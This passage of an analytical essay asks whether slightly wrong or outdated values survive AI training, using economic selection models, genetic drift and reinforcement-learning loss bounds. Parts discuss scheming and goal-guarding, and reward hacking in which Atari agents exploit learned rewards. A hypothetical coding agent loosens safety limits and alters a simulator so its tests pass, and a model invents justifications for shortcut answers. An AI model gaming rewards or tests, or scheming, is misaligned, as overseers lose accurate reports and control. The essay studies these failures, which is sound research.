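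A zero gradient therefore creates no pressure either to correct an outdated value or to preserve it. In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the point that a goal with no effect on performance could "float around". Training might turn a paperclip-maximiser into a staple-maximiser, since both would seek reward equally hard. *Superintelligence’s goals are likely to be random* similarly predicts that training will keep replacing one agent with a more capable one that stores its goals elsewhere in the network, so the resulting goals would be random rather than old. The stronger claim thus undermines the conclusion that outdated values stay, even though it seems to support it.

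One reader asked whether the claim requires an AI that understands itself and its training before training begins. The author replied that it requires only that the network could come to implement such an agent, and that such agents perform better than some others. That seems right, but the claim does not apply before the network implements such an agent. Carlsmith (2023) notes in *Scheming AIs* that until a model knows it is in training, goals that lower its reward will put it at a disadvantage.

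Carlsmith also doubts that training can improve an agent's skills without changing its goals. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years, in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce good stacking. Carlsmith suspects that the altruist, even while trying hard, would come to love well-stacked bricks and be revolted by badly stacked ones. If habits, tastes and skills overlap in this way, training changes goals even when it targets only performance.

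A model that seeks reward for the sake of another goal may also need extra computation. Carlsmith roughly calculates that a network has just under 10,000 steps in which to process an input, and that it uses at least ten to get from its distant goal to the conclusion that it should seek reward. A model that sought reward for its own sake could use that computation, about 0.1 per cent of the total, on the task. The gradient would then be small instead of zero. But the extra computation is the same whether the hidden goal is paperclips or staples, so the gradient would favour models without hidden goals and not one hidden goal over another. Carlsmith thinks a difference this small could easily be lost among other factors, such as how early training stops.

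The evidence on whether capable models reason in this way is mixed. According to *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 shows no sign of it in ordinary training. The post suggests this may be partly because reinforcement learning leaves most of the human-like habits from pretraining in place. If so, slack can preserve good dispositions as well as bad ones. A commenter objected that an experimental OpenAI model tries at great length to guess what earns reward. The author replied that the examples came from settings designed to invite such behaviour.

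### What has still to be tested

The maze experiments support the first step of the argument, at least for simple agents. The other steps are also empirical, except the inference that a valuation will stay if nothing removes it. Researchers would have to find out how much reward a real system loses by keeping an outdated valuation, how long the valuation survives further training despite the lost reward, and whether the system still pursues what it values when it knows that it is useless.

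*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* proposes an experiment on how long a habit survives when it slightly lowers reward. Researchers would start with a model that begins its written reasoning with a short passage of scheming. They would then give it about as much reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1-Zero received, with a mild penalty for length, so the passage would reduce the reward a little every time. The paper gives a 75 per cent chance that the passage would survive, which is a prediction rather than an experimental result.

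The passage's survival would not necessarily mean that its effect on reward was too small to matter. GRPO, the training algorithm, compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. If every attempt contained the passage, GRPO would have no attempt without it to reinforce, even if the passage lowered reward considerably. The prediction is based on poor exploration as well as slack, so the experiment would need some attempts that leave the passage out.

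The keys program would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could continue its training in mazes where keys are plentiful, vary how much time each surplus key wastes, and record how long the hoarding lasts. If the hoarding always disappeared, only more slowly when surplus keys wasted little time, then the original training was too short. The argument holds only if hoarding that wastes little time remains after the program has otherwise stopped improving.

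## The view that steady pressure removes even cheap errors

In Akerlof and Yellen's account, a sticky firm keeps its old price because nobody there thinks the loss is worth correcting. But an error can also disappear without anyone correcting it, if those who don't make it gradually outcompete those who do. If training works this way, the keys program's hoarding would eventually disappear, however little time it wasted.

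### Selection among firms

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago on randomly chosen roads. Only one road has petrol stations, so eventually only the travellers on that road are still moving. If the petrol then moved to another road, some of the stranded travellers could set off again, and the pattern of traffic would change although nobody had changed course. An economy could adapt to new conditions in the same way if its firms differed slightly. Firms that happened to be closer to the new best position would grow, and the others would shrink.

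Milton Friedman gave the argument its best-known form in 1953. According to Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), he held that selection by profit made it reasonable to assume that firms maximise, whatever their managers think about. A firm that doesn't maximise might disappear because it uses up its own capital or because investors stop giving it more.

This gives a reason for the share of sticky firms to fall, which Akerlof and Yellen's model lacks. But the share would fall very slowly. In their main example, a sticky firm earns 0.080 per cent less profit than a maximising one. If firms grow by reinvesting their profits, and a maximising firm grows by 5 per cent a year, a sticky firm that lost the same fraction of its profit every year would grow by 4.996 per cent. It would take about 18,000 years to fall to half its rival's size.

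Alchian made a weaker claim than Friedman. He argued that a firm survives if it makes a profit, even if it could have made a larger one. He compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. Likewise, if every firm in a market keeps its old price, none of them falls behind a competitor that has changed its price.

Later work raised doubts about the argument even where some firms maximise. Dutta and Radner (1999), whose results Blume and Easley summarise, studied firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay their owners. Such a firm pays out so much that a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it, while a more cautious firm has some chance of surviving forever. Blume and Easley also found that the most profitable way to run a firm can change as capital moves between firms and alters prices. Inefficient firms can then drive out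 efficient ones, and the economy may never settle down.

### Selection among traders

The argument works better in financial markets, under certain assumptions. Economists call markets complete if people can trade claims on every possible future event. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that when markets are complete, only traders' beliefs and patience determine who survives. If all traders are equally patient and their total consumption stays within fixed bounds, the wealth share of any trader whose beliefs are less accurate than another's shrinks toward zero. Sandroni (2000) reached a similar result for a more specific economy.

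*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives an example simple enough to work by hand. Two traders bet repeatedly on an event with two outcomes, such as a coin toss. Each saves the same fraction of its wealth and divides the savings between claims on heads and claims on tails, in proportion to how likely it thinks each outcome is. With logarithmic utility, this is the best a trader can do given its beliefs. The price of a claim on heads is then the average of the two traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

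Suppose a coin is fair. One trader knows this, and the other thinks heads has a probability of 0.55. When the coin lands heads, the mistaken trader has put 0.55 of its savings on the winning side and the other trader only 0.50, so the ratio of the mistaken trader's wealth to its rival's is multiplied by 1.1. After tails, the ratio is multiplied by 0.9. One head and one tail therefore multiply it by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, a relative loss of 1 per cent every two tosses. At that rate the ratio halves in about 138 tosses.

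If the mistaken trader believes 0.51 instead, the two factors are 1.02 and 0.98, and their product is 0.9996. The ratio now takes about 3,465 tosses to halve. An error one-fifth as large therefore takes 25 times as long to remove.

For an error of d, the factors are 1 + 2d and 1 − 2d, and their product is 1 − 4d². The gain after heads and the loss after tails cancel to first order, leaving only the square. The general measure of the loss is the relative entropy of the trader's belief,

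I = Σ ρₛ log(ρₛ/bₛ)

where ρₛ is the true probability of outcome s and bₛ is the probability the trader gives it. The logarithm of the wealth ratio falls by this amount per toss on average, if the other trader's beliefs are correct. For a fair coin,

I = −½ log(1 − 4d²) ≈ 2d²

This has the same form as the loss ½k·d² in the keys example, with a curvature of 4.

| Mistaken belief about heads | Average fall in the log of the wealth ratio per toss | Tosses to halve the ratio | Tosses until the mistaken trader, starting with half the wealth, has 1% |
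|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.0204 | 34 | 225 |
| 0.55 | 0.0050 | 138 | 914 |
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | 3,465 | about 23,000 |

Blume and Easley point out that wealth in this market changes exactly as probabilities do under Bayes' rule. If a statistician started with two theories of the coin, 0.50 and 0.55, and updated after every toss, the odds between the theories would follow the same path as the traders' wealth ratio. This helps explain why cheap errors last. If a belief costs its holder very little, the evidence barely distinguishes it from the truth, so the market needs a great many tosses to reject it.

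Selection can't make the price settle at the true probability if no trader holds that belief. If one trader puts the probability of heads at 0.55 and the only other trader puts it at 0.60, the first trader ends up with all the wealth, and the price of heads settles at 0.55.

### When another advantage outweighs the error

Selection acts on everything that affects a trader's wealth, and accuracy is only part of it. Blume and Easley combine accuracy with patience in a survival index,

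s = log β − I

where β is the discount factor, which measures how much a trader values next period's consumption relative to this period's. In the coin example it is also the fraction of wealth that the trader saves. Any trader whose index is below someone else's vanishes.

If a trader with correct beliefs saves 95 per cent of its wealth each period, a trader who puts the probability at 0.55 will drive it out of the market by saving 95.5 per cent. A trader who puts the probability at 0.51 needs to save only 95.02 per cent. The gain from saving more is first-order, while the loss from being wrong is second-order, so the smaller the error, the more easily an unrelated advantage can offset it.

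The extra saving may even result from the error. Blume and Easley explain that traders who are too optimistic about an asset may push its price so high that traders with correct beliefs prefer to spend more now and save less. When markets are incomplete, the traders with correct beliefs can then vanish from the market. In *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (2010), they add that selection can also fail if consumption grows too quickly.

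Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studies investors who disagree about the average growth rate of the economy. If everyone has the same preferences, investors with incorrect beliefs cannot survive in the limit, but Yan's calibrations show that eliminating them is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor with persistently and substantially wrong beliefs may come to dominate the market. Survival in Yan's model depends on attitudes to risk as well as on patience.

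A rough calculation, much simpler than Yan's model, suggests why selection takes so long here. Suppose growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and an investor with logarithmic utility overestimates its average by 0.2 points. If growth is normally distributed, the relative entropy is 0.2²/(2 × 2²), or 0.005 a year. The investor's wealth would take about 139 years to halve relative to that of an equally patient investor with correct beliefs. Few investors last that long, and few economies keep a stable growth rate for that long.

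Easley and Yang, in *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, find similarly slow selection against investors who dislike losses more than they like gains. After 100 years in their calibrated economies, such an investor still has, on average, more than half of its initial wealth share. A 2 per cent difference in patience can let that investor dominate. These investors have correct beliefs and unusual preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence about mistakes. But it shows that investors can lose influence much faster than wealth, because the loss-averse investors choose to stay out of the stock market and so stop affecting stock prices while they are still fairly rich.

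### Many small errors at once

Selection can be much faster when an error affects many decisions. In *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013) calibrate a model with several assets and find that an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20 per cent loses almost 95 per cent of their wealth in about 25 years. They contrast this with earlier single-asset studies, in which irrational investors did only modestly worse.

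The coin example suggests how this could happen. A trader who believes the probability is 0.55 loses an average of 0.5 per cent relative to its rival on each toss. If the two bet on a hundred separate coins at once and the trader is equally wrong about all of them, its wealth relative to the rival's halves in one or two rounds. The loss from each error is still second-order and no larger than before, but the trader makes a hundred times as many errors per round. An outdated valuation that affects almost everything an agent does should therefore disappear sooner than one that matters only occasionally, even if a single mistake does equal harm in both cases.

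Frequent change has a similar effect on an agent that is always slightly behind. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, considers a trader who copies the beliefs of whoever has been most successful. Two other traders are equally inaccurate and keep overtaking each other. Each time the lead changes, the copier follows the old leader until the new one has moved ahead, and loses a little during the delay. These losses accumulate until the copier is ruined, even though switching costs nothing and the copier eventually corrects every outdated belief.

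An accurate agent may still lose for a while if it has to learn. In a simulation from *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), a trader that quickly settles on nearly correct beliefs does better at first than a trader that takes longer to reach correct beliefs. The slower learner eventually holds almost all the wealth almost all the time. An old valuation could have the same early advantage over a better one that an agent is still acquiring.

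### When chance outweighs selection

The coin calculations describe a typical run of tosses, but an actual run could favour either trader. Alchian illustrates how long luck can last with a game devised by the mathematician Émile Borel. A million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss no longer has the lead. About a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years. If the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs are still playing after a thousand years. A firm that has survived for a century may also have been lucky.

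In the market, the mistaken trader's expected loss grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the typical effect of luck grows with the square root of that number, so luck matters more at first. If the traders start with equal wealth, the one who believes 0.55 has about a 28 per cent chance of being ahead after 138 tosses and about a 2 per cent chance after 1,600. For a trader who believes 0.51, the chance takes 40,000 tosses to fall to about 2 per cent.

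In biology, chance can do more than delay selection. The geneticist Tomoko Ohta argued in 1973 that many mutations are slightly harmful, but that the harm is too small for selection to remove them reliably. A population has a limited number of members, and some leave more offspring than others through luck alone. A mutation's frequency therefore drifts up and down at random, and a harmful one can spread until every member carries it. This is the nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution. According to the theory, chance outweighs selection roughly when

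|s| < 1/Nₑ

where s is the difference in fitness that the mutation makes and Nₑ is the effective population size. The latter is the size of an idealised population in which chance would be as strong as it is in the real one.

Suppose each copy of a mutation lowers fitness by 0.01 per cent, so that s is −0.0001. In a population with an effective size of 1,000, the reciprocal of that size is 0.001, ten times the fitness difference. By a standard formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura, the mutation is then about 81 per cent as likely to spread to the whole population as one with no effect on fitness. With an effective size of 100,000, the reciprocal is 0.00001, a tenth of the fitness difference, and the same mutation has practically no chance of spreading to the whole population.

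If the loss of fitness is second-order, the condition determines how wide a gap can be before selection outweighs chance. A loss of ½k·d² is smaller than 1/Nₑ whenever the gap d is below √(2/(k·Nₑ)). This is the formula for the widest gap that survives under a tolerance of L, with 1/Nₑ in place of L. With a curvature of 2, as in the keys example, and an effective population of 10,000, chance would outweigh selection against gaps smaller than 0.01.

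Blume and Easley warn that their models are "distinctly not biological", and luck does affect market and biological selection differently. A trader in their market can fall to a millionth of the total wealth and still recover, so bad luck is never permanent and the better beliefs win in the long run. In a finite population, a lineage that dies out cannot come back unless the same mutation happens again. Firms are closer to the biological case, since a bankrupt firm can't stay in the market until its luck improves.

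When chance plays no part, selection eventually removes any error that puts its holder at even a slight disadvantage, as long as a better alternative is present and conditions stay the same. Some reinforcement learning follows the same law when it shifts probability from one plan to another.

Longer training of that kind would reduce Carlsmith's slack, but with diminishing returns. In the coin market, a trader who was wrong by 0.001 would take about 347,000 tosses to lose half their wealth relative to their rival's, a hundred times as long as one wrong by 0.01. If the probability of heads shifted slightly every thousand tosses, selection would hardly have begun to remove the smallest errors before the best belief changed again.

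## The view that small errors in values are not cheap

Selection is slow to remove small errors in an agent's behaviour because the resulting losses are second-order. An outdated valuation is instead an error in what the agent values, and a small error of that kind can change the agent's behaviour completely.

### Choosing between distinct plans

Suppose the keys agent must enter one of two rooms and can no longer divide its time as it likes. The left room holds chests worth 10, and the right room holds keys worth 9.9. If the agent overrates keys by 0.5 per cent, it still goes left and loses nothing. If it overrates them by 2 per cent, it values the right room at about 10.1 and goes there every time.

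*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a general version of this for reinforcement learning. A small change in the reward changes the value of each action only slightly, but where two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change can alter which one the best policy takes. Xu expects ties to be common in language models, because many chains of reasoning can lead to the same correct answer.

Such a switch may still do little harm. The agent that enters the wrong room loses only 0.1, because a slight overvaluation can reverse its choice only when the rooms are nearly equal in value. If each of its estimates is wrong by at most e, the room it rejects may be worth e more than it thinks and the room it enters e less, so it loses at most 2e, and this worst-case loss is first-order in e.

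Averaged over many choices, the loss can again be proportional to the square of the error. Suppose an agent faces many pairs of rooms whose differences in worth are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it always overrates the worse room by e. It chooses wrongly only when the difference is smaller than e. This happens in a fraction e of cases, and the agent then loses e/2 on average. Its average loss over all choices is therefore ½e², which is 0.005 for an error of 0.1 and 0.00005 for an error of 0.01.

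Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the average loss grows no faster than the error raised to the power 1 + ζ, where ζ is larger when near-ties are rarer. In the example with evenly spread differences, ζ is 1. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, derives a similar exponent, 1 + α/p, and proves that it cannot be improved. Here α corresponds to ζ, and p is larger when the measure of error gives more weight to the worst situations. If p is 1, the exponent matches Farahmand's, but as p grows it falls towards 1 and the loss approaches first order again.

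The second-order result also holds for values in some problems with continuous actions. Duan and Wainwright (2024), in *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning*, prove that the loss grows with the square of the error in estimated values if a small change in policy changes what happens later by no more than a proportional amount. They tested this on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth between two hills to build enough speed to climb one. Estimation errors usually shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so a loss that depends on the square of the error should shrink in inverse proportion to the amount of data, and the car's shortfall shrank at roughly that rate.

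So an error in values can cause as little loss as an error in behaviour when choices are smooth, or when near-ties are rare and the errors don't compound. The losses become a problem when an agent makes the same mistake at every step.

### When an error repeats

Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards by a factor, γ, per step, as Blume and Easley's traders discounted future consumption. A reward t steps away has a weight of γᵗ. When γ is 0.99, the weights add up to 100, and the agent's planning horizon is in effect about 100 steps.

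Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, consider an agent that estimates how much reward it can expect from each state onwards and always takes the action that looks best. If no estimate is wrong by more than e, the agent's total loss is at most

2γe / (1 − γ)

The reasoning extends the choice between two rooms. The agent compares the states its actions lead to, which are one step away, so a single wrong choice loses at most 2γe. If it makes an equally bad choice at every later step, the losses add up to 2γe × (1 + γ + γ² + ...) = 2γe/(1 − γ).

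| Discount factor | Steps ahead, roughly | Largest loss if e is 0.01 | Largest loss if e is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.98 | 0.198 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19.98 | 1.998 |

The bound grows linearly with the error and also increases with the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, it rises from 1.98 to 3.98 if the agent also misjudges immediate rewards by up to 0.01.

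Whether a loss of 1.98 is large depends on the units. If the agent can earn up to 1 at each step, its total can reach 100, so a loss of 1.98 is about 2 per cent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) takes the error as a percentage of the value and concludes that a 1 per cent error could cause a loss of up to 198 per cent, which it describes as "pessimistic but finite". If rewards are never negative, an agent can't lose more than 100 per cent, so on that reading the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss.

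Singh and Yee presented their result as reassurance that small errors could not lead to arbitrarily bad performance. The result limits the loss but does not show that a typical agent comes close to that limit. An actual case is needed to show that a slight error in values can be ruinous.

### Mistaking a means for an end

Marklund and colleagues construct such a case with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Whenever it chooses to move, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to the terminal goal, where the reward is a large number M, and then return to the common state. The human wants the highest possible average reward per step.

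In the diagrams, ε is 1/15 and M is 20. An agent that always moves takes 17 steps on average to complete a round trip, 15 of them in the common state and one at each goal. It collects 20 − 1 = 19 per round trip, so it earns 19/17, or about 1.12, per step, the highest average any policy can achieve. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because it is one step away from a reward of 20. Marklund and colleagues define a state's value, V*, as the reward an optimal agent can expect from that state onwards, above its long-run average. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 16.76 and the terminal goal 18.88.

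Now suppose the agent maximises a different reward, r̂, which mixes the true reward r with this value. Marklund and colleagues say that r̂ conflates the two if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

for some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The numbers c, which is positive, and k allow for changes of scale and starting point, which make no difference to which policy is best. The degree of conflation is β. If it were 0, r̂ would be equivalent to the true reward, and if it is 1, the agent treats value itself as reward.

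The table shows the results for c = 1 and k = 0. The agent moves or stays, whichever has the higher average r̂.

| Degree of conflation | r̂ at the instrumental goal | Average r̂ from always moving | Average r̂ from staying at the instrumental goal | True reward the agent earns per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 0.12 | 1.13 | 1.24 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| 0.13 | 1.31 | 1.24 | 1.31 | −1 |

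At 12 per cent conflation the agent loses nothing. At 13 per cent it adopts the worst policy available.

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this. For any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, every policy that maximises r̂ earns −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The switch happens at a conflation of roughly ε + 1/M, which is about 1.1 per cent when ε is 1/100 and M is 1,000, and about 0.11 per cent when ε is 1/1,000 and M is 10,000.

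By the theorem, any degree of conflation, however slight, is disastrous in some environment. But in any given environment, such as the one an agent is already training in, a slight enough degree of conflation does no harm. The result therefore shows that nobody can tell how small an error must be to do no harm without knowing the environment, not that every small error is very harmful.

### Why the plan changes so abruptly

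Marklund and colleagues explain the jump geometrically. Each policy divides the agent's time among the three states, and the possible divisions form a triangle. One corner represents always staying in the common state, another always staying at the instrumental goal, and the top corner always moving. A reward corresponds to a direction, and the best policy is the corner that lies farthest in that direction.

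In the keys example, a slight change in conditions moved the peak of the rounded hill slightly. On a triangle, a slight change of direction usually leaves the best policy at the same corner, but when the direction passes the perpendicular to one of the sides, the best policy jumps from one end of that side to the other.

When ε is small, the agent can't visit the terminal goal often, so the triangle is very flat and the perpendicular to its upper side points almost straight up. When M is large, the true reward also points almost straight up. The two directions are then so close that a slight tilt towards value moves the reward across the perpendicular.

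Whether the error in values is small depends on how it is measured. At 13 per cent conflation, r̂ assigns the instrumental goal 1.31 instead of −1. That error of 2.31 is small compared with a reward of 20, but it is about twice what the best policy earns per step. An agent whose reward is wrong by at most 2.31 in any state could lose up to 4.62 per step, and this one loses 2.12. The loss is out of proportion to the degree of conflation, but not to the error in the reward. Still, the degree of conflation may be the more relevant measure, because if people value a means for what it leads to, the error will grow with the size of that later reward.

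Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive in this way. Some states offer a high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and others have a high value and allow frequent visits but give a reward well below the average. They suggest that therapy for obsessive compulsive disorder might have both properties. A patient who keeps checking the locks may begin treatment by resisting the urge for a minute, then work up to longer periods. An AI therapist rewarded partly for these early exercises could repeat them indefinitely, whereas a cured patient would leave and bring no further reward. The therapist is hypothetical. Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work.

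### Stuck at the top of a ladder

The way people give feedback could cause a learned reward to include means. In a common method, people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a program called a reward model infers what reward would explain their choices. The method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip. If they also consider how promising the situation looks at the end, the reward model may count that promise as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that when each clip is a single step and the data are unlimited, the learned reward equals the optimal value function, V*, apart from a constant. In their example, the agent then ends up at the instrumental goal even if the terminal reward is only 1.08. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

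The closest real example Marklund and colleagues give comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The result is old, and the agents were far simpler than current AI systems. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key. According to Marklund and colleagues, the learned reward gave credit for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. It could collect that credit repeatedly, whereas completing the level would have ended the game.

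The error may not have come from a person anticipating the key, though, because in most of the experiments a program compared the clips using the true score. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the reward model was less accurate over short intervals, and that an agent could exploit rewards whose timing was slightly wrong. Rewarding an agent just before it earns the real reward has much the same effect as rewarding a means to it, so the example supports the mechanism better than the explanation of where the error came from.

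### Small losses in training, large losses for others

An error in behaviour can also do little harm to the agent and a lot to someone else. Suppose that the keys agent spends a share x of its time collecting keys, that this harms bystanders by 0.5x, and that training doesn't count this harm.

| Gap d | Reward lost in training | Extra cost to bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

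Bystanders lose five times as much as the agent when the gap is 0.1, and fifty times as much when it is 0.01.

The bystanders' loss is first-order because, as in an already distorted economy, the starting point was not optimal for them. Even an agent with updated values would spend 0.20 of its time on keys and cause them a loss of 0.10. The outdated valuation adds another 0.05, but most of the harm comes from leaving bystanders out of the reward. An agent that instead undervalued keys, and spent only 0.10 of its time on them, would cause the bystanders 0.05 less harm than the updated agent.

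Ties between plans make this worse. When two plans earn the same reward, even a tiny error in values can determine the choice between them without reducing reward in training, and the plans may not be equally good for everyone else. Xu gives the example of a model rewarded only for correct answers, which may find an answer by a shortcut and then invent a plausible justification. It earns the same reward as it would for honest reasoning, but a user who relies on the justification is worse off.

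Discounting can also make a complete failure look like a small loss. Singh and Yee warn that when an agent's only task is to reach a goal, a policy that never reaches it may score only slightly less than one that does. If the goal is worth 1 and lies 50 steps away, and the discount factor is 0.9, a policy that never reaches it loses about 0.005.

### Would training notice?

One reply is that an error which loses a lot of reward is also easy for training to detect. If an agent had slightly wrong values but training used the true reward, staying at the instrumental goal would earn −1 per step instead of 1.12, which would give training an unusually strong signal. If this reply is right, small errors in values may well lose a lot of reward at first, but those that survive training will mostly be the ones that lose little, as the near-rationality argument predicts.

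This is a good reply when the reward is right and the situations where errors cause large losses occur in training. But in Marklund and colleagues' example, the reward itself is wrong. The agent is maximising r̂ perfectly, so leaving the instrumental goal would count as a mistake in training, and more training would only make the agent better at staying there.

Ibarz and colleagues saw this happen when they froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Hero* and *Private Eye*, the model's reward kept rising while the actual score collapsed. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports the same pattern across a wide range of environments, where optimising an imperfect reward beyond a certain point often lowered performance on the true one. It proposes stopping training early as one remedy. That would limit the damage from a wrong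 reward, but it would also make it easier for outdated values to go uncorrected.

The Atari experiments also offer a better remedy, which is to keep updating the reward model during training. The agents went on exploiting the reward model only when it was frozen. When annotators kept comparing new clips, they could rate the bad behaviour lower as soon as it became common, and the updated model stopped rewarding it. The original reply therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that a large loss is easy to correct if someone can see it and can still change the reward.

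Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that designers can usually fix a reward once they have identified a problem, but argue that there are too many possible problems to rule out in advance. In their hypothetical example, an electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down for protection, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger a shutdown and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Their proof that a safe reward would need an impractical amount of information relies on strong assumptions, chiefly that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about dissimilar outcomes. People can often generalise further than that, so designing a safe reward may be easier than the proof implies.

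Training also fails to correct errors whose losses fall outside it, as the bystanders' loss does. An old valuation that causes no loss in training may be disastrous in use if the situations in which it is wrong are rare or absent in training.

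## Do people correct errors only when they become costly?

The near-rationality argument depends on errors persisting when they cause only small losses. Akerlof and Yellen assumed this when they fixed the share of sticky firms in advance. The reply that training will detect a large loss relies on the other half of the idea, that errors causing large losses get corrected. Economists have looked for evidence of both in how people spend, work and set pay.

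### Spending whatever comes in

According to the standard theory of saving, people plan their spending around what they expect to earn over their lives. Someone who learns in May of a bonus due in December should start spending slightly more in May and should not change their spending when the money arrives. Tests on national data have often rejected the theory, because total spending follows current income too closely.

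Cochrane (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption*, calculated how much a consumer would lose by spending exactly their income each quarter instead of following the optimal plan. The loss was typically less than 10 cents to $1 a quarter.

A rough calculation suggests why it is so small. Suppose a person spends $5,000 a quarter and strays from the best level by 1 per cent, which is about as much as national income per head tends to move in a quarter. The loss is roughly

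½γ × 0.01² × $5,000

where γ measures how much the person dislikes uneven spending. If γ is 2, the loss is 50 cents. Few people would spend an hour on a budget to save that.

Cochrane concluded that the theory makes no predictions about national data that are robust to small costs, such as those of gathering information or making a transaction. With enough data, a statistical test can decisively reject the theory even when consumers lose almost nothing by departing from it. Cochrane later used the term "economic standard errors" for the range of behaviour around a prediction that would lose consumers only a trivial amount. Observed spending within that range is only weak evidence against the theory.

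The calculation shows how much a mistake costs, but it doesn't show that anyone leaves the mistake uncorrected because the loss is small. It also concerns a hypothetical consumer who receives the national average income, which is far steadier than most people's pay. If a household's spending were off by 10 per cent instead of 1, the loss in the example would be $50 a quarter, a hundred times as much, and some households would presumably correct an error that large.

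### How far a 1 per cent tolerance stretches

Chetty (2009), in *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions*, fixes the loss that people will accept and works out how large a mistake it allows. In the model, people may depart from their best choice for any reason, including habit, inattention or the cost of changing, as long as the average loss stays below a share δ of what they spend on the good.

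Suppose the good has a price elasticity of ε, so that a 1 per cent rise in its price lowers the best amount to buy by ε per cent. Let g be the proportional gap between what a person buys and the best amount. The first-order term vanishes at the peak, as before, and the loss as a share of spending on the good is approximately

g² / (2ε)

The elasticity appears here because it reveals the curvature. If someone would buy the same amount of a medicine at almost any price, having too little of it must do great harm, so the payoff falls steeply on either side of the best amount. If someone readily buys less when the price rises, the peak is flatter. The curvature turns out to be 1/ε. Setting the loss equal to δ and solving for the gap gives

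g = √(2εδ)

The widest gap that survives is √(2L/k), where L is the loss people tolerate and k is the curvature, equal to 1/ε for an elasticity of ε. If the elasticity is 1 and people tolerate a loss of 1 per cent, they may buy about 14 per cent more or less than they should.

A range this wide can hide a real response to prices. Suppose people begin by buying 14 per cent too little, and a price rise then lowers the best amount by 28 per cent. If they keep buying the same amount, they are now buying 14 per cent too much, which is still within the tolerance. An economist might conclude that they don't care about the price. One large price change is more informative than several small ones. By Chetty's formula, if people do not respond at all to a 20 per cent change, the true elasticity could still be as high as 2, but if they do not respond to a 40 per cent change, it can be no higher than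 0.5.

Chetty applied this to taxes and working hours. Most studies of individual workers had found that hours barely respond to tax changes. But a worker with an elasticity of 0.33 who ignores a 10 per cent change in take-home pay loses only about 0.17 per cent of earnings. Ignoring the US Tax Reform Act of 1986 would have cost everyone except top earners less than 2 per cent of their income a year, and studies found short-run responses only among top earners. This fits the idea that people act when enough is at stake, but it is not conclusive, because top earners also have more freedom to change how and when they receive their income.

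Fifteen estimates of how hours and taxable income respond to taxes are consistent if people tolerate a loss of 0.5 per cent of earnings rather than adjust. The elasticity that reconciles them is 0.33, so a 10 per cent rise in take-home pay would eventually increase hours by about 3.3 per cent, leaving aside the effect of being richer. This agrees with comparisons between countries, where people have had years to adjust to different tax rates. Because the cross-country figures had previously looked too high, the agreement gives some independent support for taking these tolerated losses into account.

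### All-or-nothing choices

A decision about whether to work at all has no smooth peak, so the loss from choosing wrongly is first-order. If a job is worth $2,000 a year more to someone than staying at home, they lose the whole $2,000 by not taking it. If the job is worth $4,000 more, they lose twice as much.

A given tolerance then allows far fewer mistakes. If people accept a loss of up to 1 per cent of a good's price, they will wrongly buy it or wrongly go without it only when its value to them is within 1 per cent of its price. With an elasticity of 1, total demand can differ from the best level by only about 1 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for a good that people can buy in any amount.

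In the two-room example, the average loss was still second-order because near-ties were rare. But each person responds to their own loss, so the average does not determine who corrects a mistake.

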